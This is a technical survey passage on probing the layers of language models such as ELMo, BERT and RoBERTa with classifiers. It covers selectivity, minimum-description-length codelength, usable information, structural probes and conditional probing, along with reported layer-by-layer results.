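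Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object to the design of control tasks. In a control task, "love" is always a noun or always a verb, which removes the ambiguity that makes tagging depend on context. The ideal solution is a lookup table that guesses the most common tag for new words. Choosing probes for selectivity therefore means choosing probes that are bad at memorizing, although memorizing words is part of knowing a language.

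These objections weaken selectivity as a way to rank layers, but it can still help detect a particular shortcut if the control matches that shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts selectivity to a case where the suspected shortcut is position. Its probes predict whether transplanting a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Transplants succeed more often with states from early in the text. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, to measure how much a probe can learn from position alone. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat the second control, so they had learned more than position.

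### Measuring effort with codelength

Voita and Titov use minimum description length (MDL) probing, which includes in its score how hard the labels are to learn. They imagine that Alice has the vectors and the labels, while Bob has only the vectors. Alice has to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible, and the number of bits is the codelength. The more easily a probe can learn to predict the labels from the vectors, the shorter the code.

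If Alice makes no use of the vectors and treats all labels as equally likely, N labels from K classes cost

L_uniform = N · log₂(K).

If both people have a probe that gives the correct label a probability p, encoding that label takes −log₂(p) bits. That is 0.07 bits for a probability of 0.95, one bit for 0.5, and 6.6 bits for 0.01, so confident mistakes require many more bits.

Bob does not start with a trained probe, and sending one would also cost bits. Online coding avoids this cost by having both people train the same probe as the labels arrive:

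1. Alice and Bob agree on the probe's architecture, training procedure and random seed.
2. Alice sends the first t₁ labels with the uniform code.
3. Both train a probe on those labels. Alice uses its probabilities to encode the next block.
4. Both train a new probe on everything sent so far, and they continue until Bob has all the labels.

The total is

L_online = t₁ log₂(K) − Σᵢ Σⱼ log₂ pᵢ(yⱼ | xⱼ).

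Here pᵢ is the probe trained on the first tᵢ labels, and j runs over the next block, from tᵢ + 1 to tᵢ₊₁. The sum over i runs from the first trained probe to the last. Voita and Titov place the block boundaries at 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.4% and so on of the dataset, roughly doubling each time up to 100%. This requires training ten probes per layer, but their training sets add up to only about the size of the full dataset.

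Compression is the uniform codelength divided by the codelength achieved with the probe, so higher is better. Suppose two layers have to encode 1,000 labels in four classes. The uniform code costs 1,000 × log₂(4) = 2,000 bits. The online codes might break down as follows:

| Labels | Bits with layer A | Bits with layer B |
|---|---|---|
| 1–50, uniform code | 100 | 100 |
| 51–100 | 50 | 80 |
| 101–200 | 60 | 100 |
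| 201–400 | 70 | 100 |
| 401–1,000 | 120 | 120 |
| Total | 400 | 500 |
| Compression | 5 | 4 |

By the last block, each label takes 0.2 bits with either layer, and the final accuracy of the two probes could be identical. Layer A still gives better compression overall because its probe learned from fewer examples.

Voita and Titov probed ELMo using an MLP with two hidden layers of 1,000 units, which has very low selectivity. The codelengths are in kilobits.

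| ELMo layer | Part of speech: accuracy | Part of speech: codelength | Control task: accuracy | Control task: codelength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 | 173 | 96.3 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 96 | 91.9 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 115 | 89.4 | 717 |

At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on arbitrary tags than on real ones, but the arbitrary tags took far more bits to encode. Layers 1 and 2 were almost tied in accuracy, yet layer 2 needed 20% more bits. This difference held whatever the probe's size. Across ten architectures, layer 1 took 87 to 96 kilobits and layer 2 took 107 to 116. The codelengths also stayed well separated across the five seeds.

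Codelength thus favours layer 1, while selectivity favours layer 2, because the two scores treat word identity differently. Word identity shortens the code if it makes the real tags easier to learn, whereas selectivity subtracts the accuracy that the probe can get by memorizing words. To find out what a layer adds beyond the word itself, a researcher can also give every probe layer 0 as input, as in conditional probing, which the next section covers.

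Codelength also separates trained networks from random ones more clearly than accuracy does. When Voita and Titov replaced the weights above ELMo's layer 0 with random ones, part-of-speech accuracy at layer 1 fell only from 97.8% to 95.7%, but the online codelength grew from 192 to 294 kilobits.

### The variational code

Alice can also send the probe itself. In the variational code, each weight is a probability distribution instead of a fixed number, and the codelength is

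L_var = KL(β ‖ α) − E[Σᵢ log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ)].

The first term is the number of bits needed to describe the probe, measured as the distance between the learned distribution of weights, β, and a distribution agreed in advance, α. The second is the expected number of bits needed to encode the labels. Training removes hidden units that take more bits to describe than they save in encoding the labels. For ELMo's layer 1, the probe's two hidden layers shrank from 1,000 units each to 55 and 35 for real tags, but only to 272 and 260 for control tags.

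Online coding is easier to set up because it uses an ordinary probe. Voita and Titov report that the two codes agree, and they do on part of speech, but they can disagree when two layers have similar codelengths. For named entities, the variational code is shorter for ELMo's layer 1 than for layer 2 (27 kilobits against 30), while the online code is shorter for layer 2 (26 against 27). The same reversal occurs in classifying relations between nouns. A difference of a few percent in codelength is therefore weak evidence for either layer.

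The codes also depend on choices made before training. *Pareto Probing* (Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues, 2020) points out that a researcher can choose α to favour particular probes. The online code has no such term. It also has no explicit penalty for model size, as *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) explains, but it depends on the learning algorithm, so changing the optimizer between layers would invalidate the comparison.

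### How dataset size affects codelength

*Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (Whitney, Song and colleagues, 2020) shows that the best representation can change with the amount of probe data. It compares two representations of a string of d bits, where the label is whether the number of 1s in certain fixed positions is odd or even. One is a noisy copy of the label, which gives good accuracy at once but never improves. The other is the raw string, which is useless until the probe has seen enough examples to work out the positions and can then predict every label correctly. Accuracy and codelength both rank the noisy copy higher on small datasets and the raw string higher on large ones.

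Two proposed scores start from a target loss instead of a dataset size. One counts the examples a probe needs to reach the target. The other, surplus description length, adds up only the loss above the target while the probe learns. Both may be impossible to calculate if the dataset is too small for a probe on any layer to reach the target, which is useful to know.

Compression still depends on dataset size, although it corrects for the number of labels and classes. *Probing Subphonemes in Morphology Models* (2025) uses it to compare languages with datasets of different sizes. If the two layers in the worked example each receive another 9,000 labels at 0.2 bits per label, their codelengths rise to 2,200 and 2,300 bits, and their compression rises from 5 and 4 to 9.1 and 8.7. The layers have not changed, but layer B's slow start now has much less effect on its score.

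Compression also depends on class balance, which complicates comparisons between tasks. If 90% of the labels in a two-class task are the same, a code based only on label frequencies takes about 0.47 bits per label, a compression of 2.1 without using any vectors. For a balanced task, the same code gives a compression of 1. Comparing each code with one based on label frequencies corrects for this.

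Some papers invert the compression ratio. *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (2025), for example, divides the online codelength by the uniform one, so lower values are better. Measuring codelength also requires a fixed set of labels, so, as *The Rediscovery Hypothesis* (2021) notes, it does not apply directly to structural probes, which predict distances in a parse tree.

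### Whether a layer can contain more than its input

Pimentel and colleagues raise a more basic objection to comparing layers. Mutual information, I(T; R), is the number of bits by which a representation R reduces uncertainty about a label T for an ideal predictor. A theorem called the data-processing inequality states that processing cannot increase it. If a model computes R from a sentence S, then

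I(T; R) ≤ I(T; S).

A layer therefore cannot contain more information about grammar than the sentence the model started with. Pimentel and colleagues add a mild assumption, that no two tokens in different contexts get the same vector. Each contextual vector then identifies its sentence, so an ideal predictor could recover the sentence and work out the label from it. This means the layer contains as much information about the label as the sentence does. A perfect probe would find the same amount of information in every contextual layer that meets the assumption, and a plot of its scores by layer would be flat.

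Pimentel and colleagues also reject the preference for simple probes. A probe q has an average cost per label, H_q(T | R), that is at least as large as the true remaining uncertainty, H(T | R). This gives a lower bound on mutual information:

I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T | R).

A more accurate probe gives a tighter bound on mutual information, so a researcher who wants to estimate it should use the most accurate probe available. For this purpose, it doesn't matter whether the representation "encodes" the property or the probe "learned the task".

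Their experiments show how far real probes are from this ideal. For each estimate, they trained 50 deep MLPs and kept the best. They compared multilingual BERT with fastText, which gives each word type one static vector. In six of eleven languages, BERT appeared to provide less information about part of speech than fastText, with a shortfall of 0.13 bits for Turkish. Under their assumption, BERT's vector identifies the word, so it cannot truly provide less information. They attribute the result to limited training data and conclude that researchers should define "ease of extraction" and measure that instead.

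### Ease of extraction

Encrypted messages show why ease of extraction matters. A message and its encrypted version contain the same mutual information about the message's topic, but only one is useful to a reader without the key. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) therefore measures information relative to a set of allowed predictors, V. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, apply this to probes. The remaining uncertainty about a label Y is the lowest average cost that any predictor in V can achieve,

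H_V(Y | R) = inf over f in V of E[−log f[R](Y)],

and the usable information is

I_V(R → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | R).

Suppose a vector contains two random bits and the label is whether they differ. The mutual information between the vector and the label is one bit, but a linear probe can do no better than guess, so the usable information for linear probes is zero. If the next layer computes the answer and adds it to the vector, the usable information for linear probes rises to one bit, while the mutual information stays the same. An MLP probe can use one bit from either layer. *Data Checklist* (2024) notes that processing makes existing information more usable without creating any, so the data-processing inequality still holds for mutual information.

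The objection therefore rules out the claim that layer 8 contains more syntax than the sentence, but not the claim that a linear probe can extract more syntax from layer 8 than from layer 2. Hewitt and colleagues accept the theorem and conclude that probing is not meant to estimate mutual information.

Pimentel and Cotterell, who both helped raise the objection, later revised their framework. Their *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) measures what a learner can extract after seeing a given number of examples. Processing can help or hurt such a learner. With very little data, BERT's high-dimensional vectors led to worse predictions than label frequencies alone, because the probe overfitted. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that computation can create learnable structure for an observer with limited computing power.

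These measures define ease differently. Usable information limits the kind of probe but does not account for how many examples the probe needs. Codelength also reflects the amount of data, as does Pimentel and Cotterell's measure. Two layers can therefore tie on one measure and differ on another without contradiction.

### Choosing a probe and a score

The choice of probe reflects a hypothesis about how the model represents a property. A linear probe tests whether a weighted sum of the vector's numbers is enough to predict the label, while an MLP can also capture nonlinear relationships. Hewitt and colleagues argue that the theory cannot show that one family of probes is correct, so the reasons for choosing one have to come from outside it.

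*Pareto Probing* recommends plotting probes' accuracy against their complexity and keeping the results that no other probe beats on both. Choosing a probe only for simplicity or only for accuracy leads to odd results. In the paper, the simplest probes did best with one-hot vectors, which merely identify the word, and did worse with BERT than with random vectors. The most accurate probes reveal more about how to build a good tagger than about the layer. A smaller version of this method for comparing layers is to use both a linear probe and an MLP. If layer 6 beats layer 8 with both, the ranking does not depend on which of the two is used. If the order changes, researchers should report which probe produced each ranking.

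The scores support different comparisons:

| Score | What it can compare | What it cannot compare |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy or F1 | Layers, with the same probe, training data and test data | How much effort each layer took, or how much of the score came from memorized words |
| Selectivity | How much different probes can memorize from the same vectors | How well two layers represent grammar, if one makes words easier to identify |
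| Codelength | Layers by accuracy and effort together, with the same labels and training procedure | Datasets of different sizes, or information from context and from the word itself |
| Compression | The same layers, on a scale adjusted for the number of labels and classes | Tasks with different class balance, or datasets large enough to hide a slow start |
| Usable information | Layers in bits, for a stated family of probes | How many examples each layer requires, or what another family could extract |

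## What single-layer probes found in ELMo and BERT

The earliest studies of the layers in ELMo and BERT mostly trained one simple probe per layer and compared the scores. The probes predicted part of speech best from fairly low layers, phrase structure from the same layers or slightly higher ones, and some relations between distant words from layers near the top. The results differ on several details, often because the studies defined or scored a task differently.

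### Three architectures

*Dissecting Contextual Word Embeddings* (Peters, Neumann and colleagues, 2018) compared the layers of an LSTM, a transformer and a convolutional network. All three learned to predict the next and previous tokens of news text, and they build layer 0 from characters. The LSTM has four layers, the transformer has six and the convolutional network has 16. Each convolutional layer combines the vectors of a few neighbouring tokens.

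Linear probes for part of speech reached 97.2% to 97.4% accuracy in all three models. Accuracy was highest at layer 1 of the LSTM, layer 2 of the transformer and layer 3 of the convolutional network.

To probe for constituents, Peters and colleagues represented each span of words by the vectors of its first and last words, together with the product and difference of the two. A linear classifier labelled every possible span, and a decoding step then resolved overlaps to produce a valid tree. The best layer of each model had an F1 score near 80, while the same classifier scored 18.1 with GloVe, a set of static word vectors. The best layer for constituents was never lower in the network than the best layer for part of speech, which they attribute to the wider context that phrase structure requires.

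The coreference test used no trained probe. It covered 904 sentences in which a third-person pronoun refers to something mentioned earlier in the sentence, and the task was to find the main noun of that earlier mention. The researchers chose pronouns because two mentions that share a word, such as "the senator" and "that senator", would have similar vectors for trivial reasons. The procedure had three steps:

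1. Take the smallest phrase of two or more words that contains the pronoun, and subtract the phrase's average vector from the pronoun's vector. This removes some of the local syntax that otherwise dominates the similarities.
2. Keep only the nouns that come before the pronoun and match it in number.
3. Choose the noun whose vector is most similar to the adjusted pronoun vector.

| Method | Accuracy |
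|---|---|
| Closest noun before the pronoun | 27% |
| First noun in the sentence | 35% |
| Closest noun that matches in number | 41% |
| First noun that matches in number | 47% |
| Context vectors, best layer of each model | 52–57% |
| A leading coreference system of the time | 64% |

The best layers were near the top of each model. Removing the rule about matching number lowered scores by only 2 to 3 points for the context vectors, compared with 12 to 14 for the simple baselines, so the context vectors already reflected number.

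The order of the tasks was the same in all three architectures, so it is not specific to LSTMs. But the test method varied by task. A trained probe can pick out any useful direction in a vector, however small, whereas the similarity of two vectors depends on all their directions. The late peak for coreference may therefore mark the layer where coreference most influences similarity, and a trained probe might have found coreference information in an earlier layer.

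### Reading a layer curve

Liu and colleagues trained linear probes on every layer of six models, which makes their results a good place to learn how to read a layer curve. These are ELMo's scores for part of speech on the English Web Treebank, a corpus of web text:

| ELMo layer | Accuracy | Errors per 1,000 words |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.71% | 103 |
| 1 | 95.61% | 44 |
| 2 | 94.52% | 55 |

Layer 0 gets nine words in ten right without any context, compared with 83.93% for GloVe. One likely reason is that ELMo's layer 0 has access to spelling, so a probe can use endings such as "-ly" and "-ing" even in rare words. Peters and colleagues found more evidence of this with word analogies. Layer 0 of their four-layer LSTM solved 74.2% of grammatical analogies, such as "bird" is to "birds" as "goat" is to "goats", but only 11.5% of those that relate capitals to countries. GloVe solved 77.9% and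 79.2%, respectively.

Layer 1 scores 5.90 points higher than layer 0 and makes fewer than half as many errors. Layer 2 scores 1.09 points lower than layer 1. How large that drop looks on a chart depends on where the vertical axis starts, so error counts are easier to judge. Layer 2 makes a quarter more errors than layer 1 but only about half as many as layer 0.

The smaller gap also favors layer 1 when the probes are linear. On the Penn Treebank, a corpus of newspaper text, Liu and colleagues measured 97.26% for layer 1 and 96.45% for layer 2, and Peters and colleagues reported 97.3% and 96.8% in the original ELMo paper. With the large MLP probes described in the previous section, however, the two layers were almost tied. Layer 1 therefore does better partly because its information is easier for a linear probe to use.

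Most of the large gain from layer 0 to layer 1 may require only that the layer mix in information from nearby words. Hewitt and Liang ran an untrained LSTM on ELMo's trained layer 0, and it came within a point of the trained layer 1 on part-of-speech tagging. This result depends on a trained layer 0, though. In a fully randomized ELMo, Liu and colleagues found that the average score across their target tasks fell from 52.14 at layer 0 to 39.26 at layer 1.

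The two contextual layers can rank in the opposite order on another task. The original ELMo paper also tested how well each layer distinguishes word senses, such as "play" in sport and "play" in a theatre. It averaged the vectors for each sense in a labelled corpus, then gave each test word the sense with the nearest average. Layer 2 scored 69.0 and layer 1 scored 67.4. Always choosing the first sense in the dictionary scored 65.9, so the gap between the layers is about half of layer 2's gain over this baseline.

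### First layers and middle layers

Liu and colleagues found that layer 1 of the LSTM models performed best on most tasks, while the best transformer layer varied by task but was usually near the middle. The table compares the two-layer ELMo with BERT-base. The coreference, part-of-speech and dependency tasks are scored by accuracy, and higher scores are better on every task.

| Task | ELMo 0 | ELMo 1 | ELMo 2 | BERT 0 | BERT, best layer | BERT 12 |
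|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 89.71 | 95.61 | 94.52 | 86.77 | 95.21 (layer 8) | 93.86 |
| Dependency relation | 78.52 | 93.01 | 91.32 | 79.15 | 93.39 (layer 8) | 91.70 |
| Great-grandparent phrase | 41.57 | 67.50 | 62.32 | 46.07 | 66.66 (layer 8) | 62.87 |
| Named entities | 64.39 | 82.85 | 82.80 | 53.50 | 82.71 (layer 9) | 80.64 |
| Grammatical errors | 18.49 | 29.37 | 26.08 | 12.63 | 43.30 (layer 11) | 39.87 |
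| Coreference | 72.89 | 71.33 | 68.46 | 74.93 | 76.88 (layer 11) | 76.78 |

Naming a single best layer can suggest more precision than the scores support. BERT-base's part-of-speech scores differ by at most 0.3 points across layers 5 to 9, and the best layer is 6 instead of 8 on the Penn Treebank, so the range describes these results better than either layer alone.

An irregular accuracy curve needs checking on a second dataset. In the OpenAI transformer, a 12-layer decoder from 2018, part-of-speech accuracy on the English Web Treebank drops from 89.93% at layer 1 to 85.27% at layer 2, which is lower than at layer 0. It also jumps from 86.62% at layer 11 to 90.87% at layer 12. On the Penn Treebank, both changes are about half a point. The larger swings on the English Web Treebank probably come from the probe's training or the data, and are weak evidence of what those layers represent.

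The coreference row seems to contradict the finding that coreference is most readable near the top. Liu and colleagues tested the same four-layer LSTM and six-layer transformer as Peters and colleagues. In the LSTM, coreference accuracy fell from 73.57% at layer 0 to 68.36% at layer 4. In the transformer, it stayed around 72–73% through layer 5, then fell to 66.35% at layer 6.

The difference probably comes from the tasks. Liu and colleagues included names and other noun phrases, and their negative examples paired a mention with a random earlier entity. A probe can then do well by checking whether the two words match, and layer 0 is well suited to this. The probe also received the product of the two vectors, which makes matches easier to detect. Even GloVe scored 72.96% on this task. Matching words doesn't help when one mention is "she" and the other is "the senator", the kind of case Peters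 and colleagues tested.

The advantage of ELMo's contextual layers also depends on how much text the model was trained on. Liu and colleagues trained another copy of ELMo on just the Penn Treebank, which has about 40,000 sentences. Its average scores barely differed across layers 0, 1 and 2 (66.53, 65.91 and 65.82). The standard model, trained on 800 million tokens, averaged 64.40, 79.05 and 77.72.

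### SentEval tasks in BERT

Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah (2019), in *What does BERT learn about the structure of language?*, ran the ten SentEval tasks on layers 1 to 12 of BERT-base, using the start marker's vector to represent each sentence. Their widely cited summary is that surface information is in the bottom layers, syntactic information in the middle and semantic information at the top.

| Task | Group | Layer 1 | Best layer | Layer 12 |
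|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | Surface | 93.9 | 96.2 (layer 3) | 69.5 |
| Word content | Surface | 24.9 | 69.8 (layer 4) | 49.1 |
| Tree depth | Syntactic | 35.9 | 41.3 (layer 6) | 34.7 |
| Top phrases of the tree | Syntactic | 63.6 | 84.1 (layer 7) | 76.5 |
| Swapped words | Syntactic | 50.3 | 87.0 (layer 9) | 86.4 |
| Tense of the main verb | Semantic | 82.2 | 90.0 (layer 9) | 89.5 |
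| Number of the subject | Semantic | 77.6 | 88.1 (layer 6) | 84.0 |
| Number of the object | Semantic | 76.7 | 82.2 (layer 7) | 78.7 |
| Replaced noun or verb | Semantic | 49.9 | 65.2 (layer 12) | 65.2 |
| Swapped clauses | Semantic | 53.9 | 78.7 (layer 9) | 74.9 |

The surface tasks peak early, but the syntactic and semantic tasks are much less clearly separated. Subject number, a semantic task in SentEval, peaks at layer 6, while swapped words, a syntactic task, peaks at layer 9. Performance on tense barely changes after layer 5, so the location of its peak means little. Only the replaced-word task peaks at the top. Mohebbi and colleagues found that the start marker also makes swapped words peak later. A later section covers a statistical reanalysis of the order of these tasks.

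Jawahar and colleagues also probed an untrained BERT with random weights. At layer 12, the untrained model scored 21.4 points higher than the trained one on sentence length. They suggest that training replaces such simple information with more complex features. Subtracting the untrained model's scores can also change which layer comes out highest. For subject number, the trained model scores highest at layer 6, but its lead over the untrained model is largest at layer 9.

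Miaschi, Brunato and colleagues (2020), in *Linguistic Profiling of a Neural Language Model*, give another reason to doubt that linguistic features divide neatly into levels across layers. They used BERT-base's representation of the start marker to predict 68 numerical features of a sentence, such as the share of nouns or the length of its longest dependency link. They then grouped the features by how their prediction scores changed from layer to layer. The groups did not match the traditional levels of linguistic analysis, and single groups mixed features of vocabulary, word class and tree structure.

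Sentence length explains part of what the probes found. For features of the parse tree, the average correlation between predicted and true values was 0.78, but sentence length alone gave 0.70. For features based on parts of speech, the figures were 0.68 and 0.27, so BERT's vectors added far more for these features.

#### Clusters and probes

Jawahar and colleagues also clustered 3,000 labelled phrases and 500 other spans by their vectors and compared the clusters with the phrase types. They measured the match with normalized mutual information, which is 0 for unrelated groupings and 1 for identical ones. The score fell from 0.38 at layer 1 to 0.19 at layer 12, and they concluded that the upper layers dilute information about phrases.

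A linear probe gave almost the opposite result when Liu and colleagues trained it on the same phrase corpus to mark phrase boundaries and types from single-word vectors. Its score rose from 75.56 at layer 1 of BERT-base to 92.64 at layer 7, and was still 89.38 at layer 12. Clustering depends on the properties that account for most of the distance between vectors. In the upper layers, phrase type seems to account for less of that distance but is still easy for a probe to detect.

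#### Agreement across intervening nouns

In "the keys to the cabinet are on the table", the verb agrees with "keys", although "cabinet" is closer. Jawahar and colleagues masked the verb and trained a classifier to predict from the vector at that position whether the verb was singular or plural. They sorted the test sentences by how many nouns between the subject and verb differ from the subject in number.

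| Intervening nouns | Average distance | Layer 1 | Layer 7 | Layer 8 | Layer 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 words | 90.89 | 95.52 | **95.68** | 95.54 |
| 1 | 5.2 words | 40.43 | 72.44 | **75.66** | 73.84 |
| 2 | 7.7 words | 23.22 | 53.03 | **58.74** | 57.96 |
| 3 | 10.5 words | 21.46 | 43.50 | 48.88 | **50.34** |
| 4 | 13.3 words | 20.00 | 41.06 | 45.49 | **48.85** |

With only two possible answers, a score of 20 is far worse than guessing. A classifier that relied on the nouns nearest the verb would produce such scores, because those nouns have the wrong grammatical number. The middle layers partly correct this. The researchers conclude that BERT needs deeper layers for long-distance dependencies, and the best layer does move from 8 to 9 for the hardest sentences. But with four intervening nouns, even layer 9 does no better than guessing, so the result mainly shows less error at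 greater depth.

An average can also hide a difference between layers. In the table, layers 7 and 8 differ by 0.16 points on the easiest sentences but by 5.71 points on sentences with two intervening nouns. If most test sentences are easy, the two layers' overall scores will be nearly equal.

### Parse trees as distances

The probes described so far predict one label at a time. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, tested whether a layer's vectors contain the whole parse tree. Their structural probe learns a matrix B that transforms every word vector, so that the squared distance between two transformed vectors,

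‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²,

matches the number of links between the two words in the tree. In "Mary bought a book", "bought" links to "Mary" and "book", and "book" links to "a". The target distance is therefore 1 for "Mary" and "bought", 2 for "Mary" and "book", and 3 for "Mary" and "a". Training adjusts B to minimize the difference between these targets and the predicted distances over all pairs of words in the training sentences.

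Squared distances can represent a tree because of Pythagoras' theorem. If every link in the tree is a step of length 1 at right angles to all the others, two words three links apart are √3 apart in space, so their squared distance is 3. Unsquared distances generally cannot reproduce a branching tree.

The researcher recovers a tree from the predicted distances by connecting all the words with the smallest total distance. The usual score is the percentage of correct links, ignoring their direction and type. A second version of the probe trains B so that the squared length of a word's transformed vector, ‖Bhᵢ‖², matches the word's depth in the tree. The depth is 0 for "bought", 1 for "Mary" and "book", and 2 for "a".

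Hewitt and Manning found suitable transformations for ELMo and BERT but not for their baselines. According to *On the Evolution of Syntactic Information Encoded by BERT's Contextualized Representations* (2021), the best layer of BERT-base was layer 7. For BERT-large, *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT* (2019) follows earlier work in using layer 16. The dependency probes of Liu and colleagues did best on similar layers, layer 8 in BERT-base and layers 16 and 17 in BERT-large. Two rather different probes point to the same region, a little past the middle of each model.

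*Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models* (2022) reports that the probe's performance improved until B had a rank of about 64 and then levelled off. A projection from BERT's 768 or 1,024 dimensions down to about 64 therefore keeps all the tree information that this probe can find.

The distances between transformed vectors match the tree only approximately. *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT* compared them with exact tree distances and found that the average squared length of a link varied with its grammatical relation. The distances also do not show which of two linked words is the head, or what relation connects them, as *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (2024) points out. An extension called the Polar Probe predicts both, and *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) uses it alongside the original structural probe.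 Another limit is that structural probes rely partly on word meaning, as the earlier pseudoword experiments showed.

Jawahar and colleagues tested for tree structure in BERT without training a probe on parse distances. For each layer, they trained a network to reconstruct BERT's sentence vector from its word embeddings and a role assigned to each word. The role was either the word's place in the parse tree, its position from the left or right, or its place in a random tree. From layer 5 upward, parse-tree roles gave the lowest error. At layer 7, for example, the error was 0.0179 with parse trees, 0.0201 with positions from the left and 0.0237 with random trees. In the lowest layers, position roles did as well as parse-tree roles or better.

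### Why scores fall near the output

Scores for many properties drop in the last layers, sometimes by a lot. In BERT-large, part-of-speech accuracy on the English Web Treebank falls from 95.80% at layer 15 to 90.84% at layer 24, below its score at layer 2. Accuracy at deciding whether two words are head and dependent falls from 89.62% at layer 17 to 83.24% at layer 24, only a point above its layer 0 score. Miaschi and colleagues found the same general decline in the last layers of BERT-base.

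The usual explanation is that the last layers specialize in the task the model was trained on. In "the dog barked", ELMo's top forward vector for "dog" is used to predict "barked", and its top backward vector is used to predict "the". Neither prediction requires the vector to encode that "dog" is a noun. Liu and colleagues propose that because the vector has a fixed size, features specific to prediction displace more general ones.

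They tested this by using the training task as a probing task. For each layer of the three ELMo models, they trained a new output classifier to predict the next and previous tokens from that layer's frozen vectors. They trained the classifiers on 6.2 million tokens of news text, tested them on another 1.6 million, and measured perplexity, which is lower when predictions are better.

In the LSTMs, perplexity was lower in higher layers, though layers 1 and 2 of the four-layer model were nearly equal. In the transformer, the top layer had the lowest perplexity, and the middle layers followed no steady trend. Across the models, layers that predicted words better tended to do worse on the linguistic tasks.

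This supports the trade-off but does not prove it, because the comparison covers few layers and both scores change with depth. The experiment also left out BERT, whose training code was not public at the time. Miaschi and colleagues offer the same explanation for BERT but did not repeat the test.

The drop does not affect every property. At layer 12 of BERT-base, the score for tense is within half a point of its peak, the score for coreference is within 0.1 points of its peak, and the score for the replaced-word task is at its maximum. The replaced-word task resembles part of BERT's training, in which the model restores tokens that were replaced at random. Liu and colleagues suggest more generally that some semantic information appears in high layers because it happens to help predict words.

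### Conditional probing

A probe's score may drop between layers because information from the context has become harder to read, or only because information that follows from the word itself has. Hewitt and colleagues separate the two cases with conditional probing, which measures what a layer adds to the information in layer 0.

To compare a layer with layer 0, researchers usually train a probe on each and subtract the scores. The difference can mislead when the two layers contain different information. Suppose a layer records the part-of-speech tags of ambiguous words, such as whether "increase" is a noun or a verb in a given sentence, but has lost the tags of words that have only one possible tag. Most words are unambiguous, so the layer would score below layer 0 and appear to contribute nothing.

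Conditional probing gives both probes access to layer 0:

1. Train a probe on layer 0 joined to the layer under study.
2. Train another probe on layer 0 joined to a vector of zeros, so that both probes have the same number of inputs.
3. Subtract the second score from the first.

The layer then gets credit only for what layer 0 lacks, and no penalty for losing what layer 0 already provides. The result is a form of the usable information defined in the previous section. With B for layer 0, R for the layer under study and Y for the label, conditional probing estimates

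I_V(R → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, R).

H_V is again the remaining uncertainty, here in bits per label, and V is the family of linear probes. Hewitt and colleagues obtained these results for ELMo, where "subtracted" means the usual comparison:

| Property | Layer 1, subtracted | Layer 2, subtracted | Layer 1, conditional | Layer 2, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 17 tags | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
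| Part of speech, detailed English tags | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Dependency relation | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Named entities | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Sentiment | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

When every probe has easy access to the word itself, layer 1 still leads layer 2 in syntax, but by less. The two layers are nearly equal in part of speech, where the lead halves from 0.04 to 0.02 bits for the 17 tags and falls to 0.01 for the detailed tags. For dependency relations it shrinks less, from 0.18 to 0.13 bits. Much of layer 1's advantage in part of speech therefore comes from easier access to the word, as Hewitt and Liang had suspected. This helps settle the disagreement in the previous section, where layer 1 did better on codelength and layer 2 on selectivity.

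The sentiment row roughly shows the error in these estimates. In theory, the conditional value cannot be lower than the subtracted one, because a probe can always ignore the extra input. Yet for layer 1 the conditional value is 0.17 and the subtracted one is 0.18. A difference of 0.01 bits, such as the one that remains for detailed tags, is therefore weak evidence that layer 1 is better.

Hewitt and colleagues then applied the method to RoBERTa-base, a 12-layer model closely related to BERT. The table shows the remaining uncertainty in bits, so lower is better.

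| RoBERTa layer | Part of speech, layer alone | Part of speech, with layer 0 | Dependency relation, layer alone | Dependency relation, with layer 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.336 | 0.335 | 1.468 | 1.466 |
| 4 | 0.117 | 0.109 | 0.627 | 0.593 |
| 8 | 0.129 | 0.108 | 0.633 | 0.598 |
| 12 | 0.161 | 0.116 | 0.746 | 0.682 |

When a probe is given only one layer of RoBERTa, its uncertainty about part of speech rises by 0.044 bits between layers 4 and 12. When it is also given layer 0, uncertainty rises by only 0.007 bits and is almost constant from layer 3 to layer 10. The part-of-speech information that fades in the upper layers is therefore mostly information already in layer 0, and the probe can still recover what the model adds from context nearly to the top layer.

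For dependency relations, by contrast, uncertainty rises by 0.119 bits between layers 4 and 12 without layer 0, and still rises by 0.089 bits with it. About three quarters of the increase therefore involves information that a linear probe cannot get from layer 0. For named entities and sentiment, adding layer 0 barely changes the shape of the curve. A loss of word identity can explain the drop near the output for part of speech, but the other properties need a different explanation, such as specialization for predicting words.

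The choice of probe still matters, because conditioning on layer 0 removes only the information that the chosen family of probes can read from it. If a later layer rearranges information about the word so that a linear probe can read what it could not read at layer 0, conditional probing counts this as a gain for the later layer, even though the information did not come from context.

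## Combining layers with mixing weights and cumulative scores

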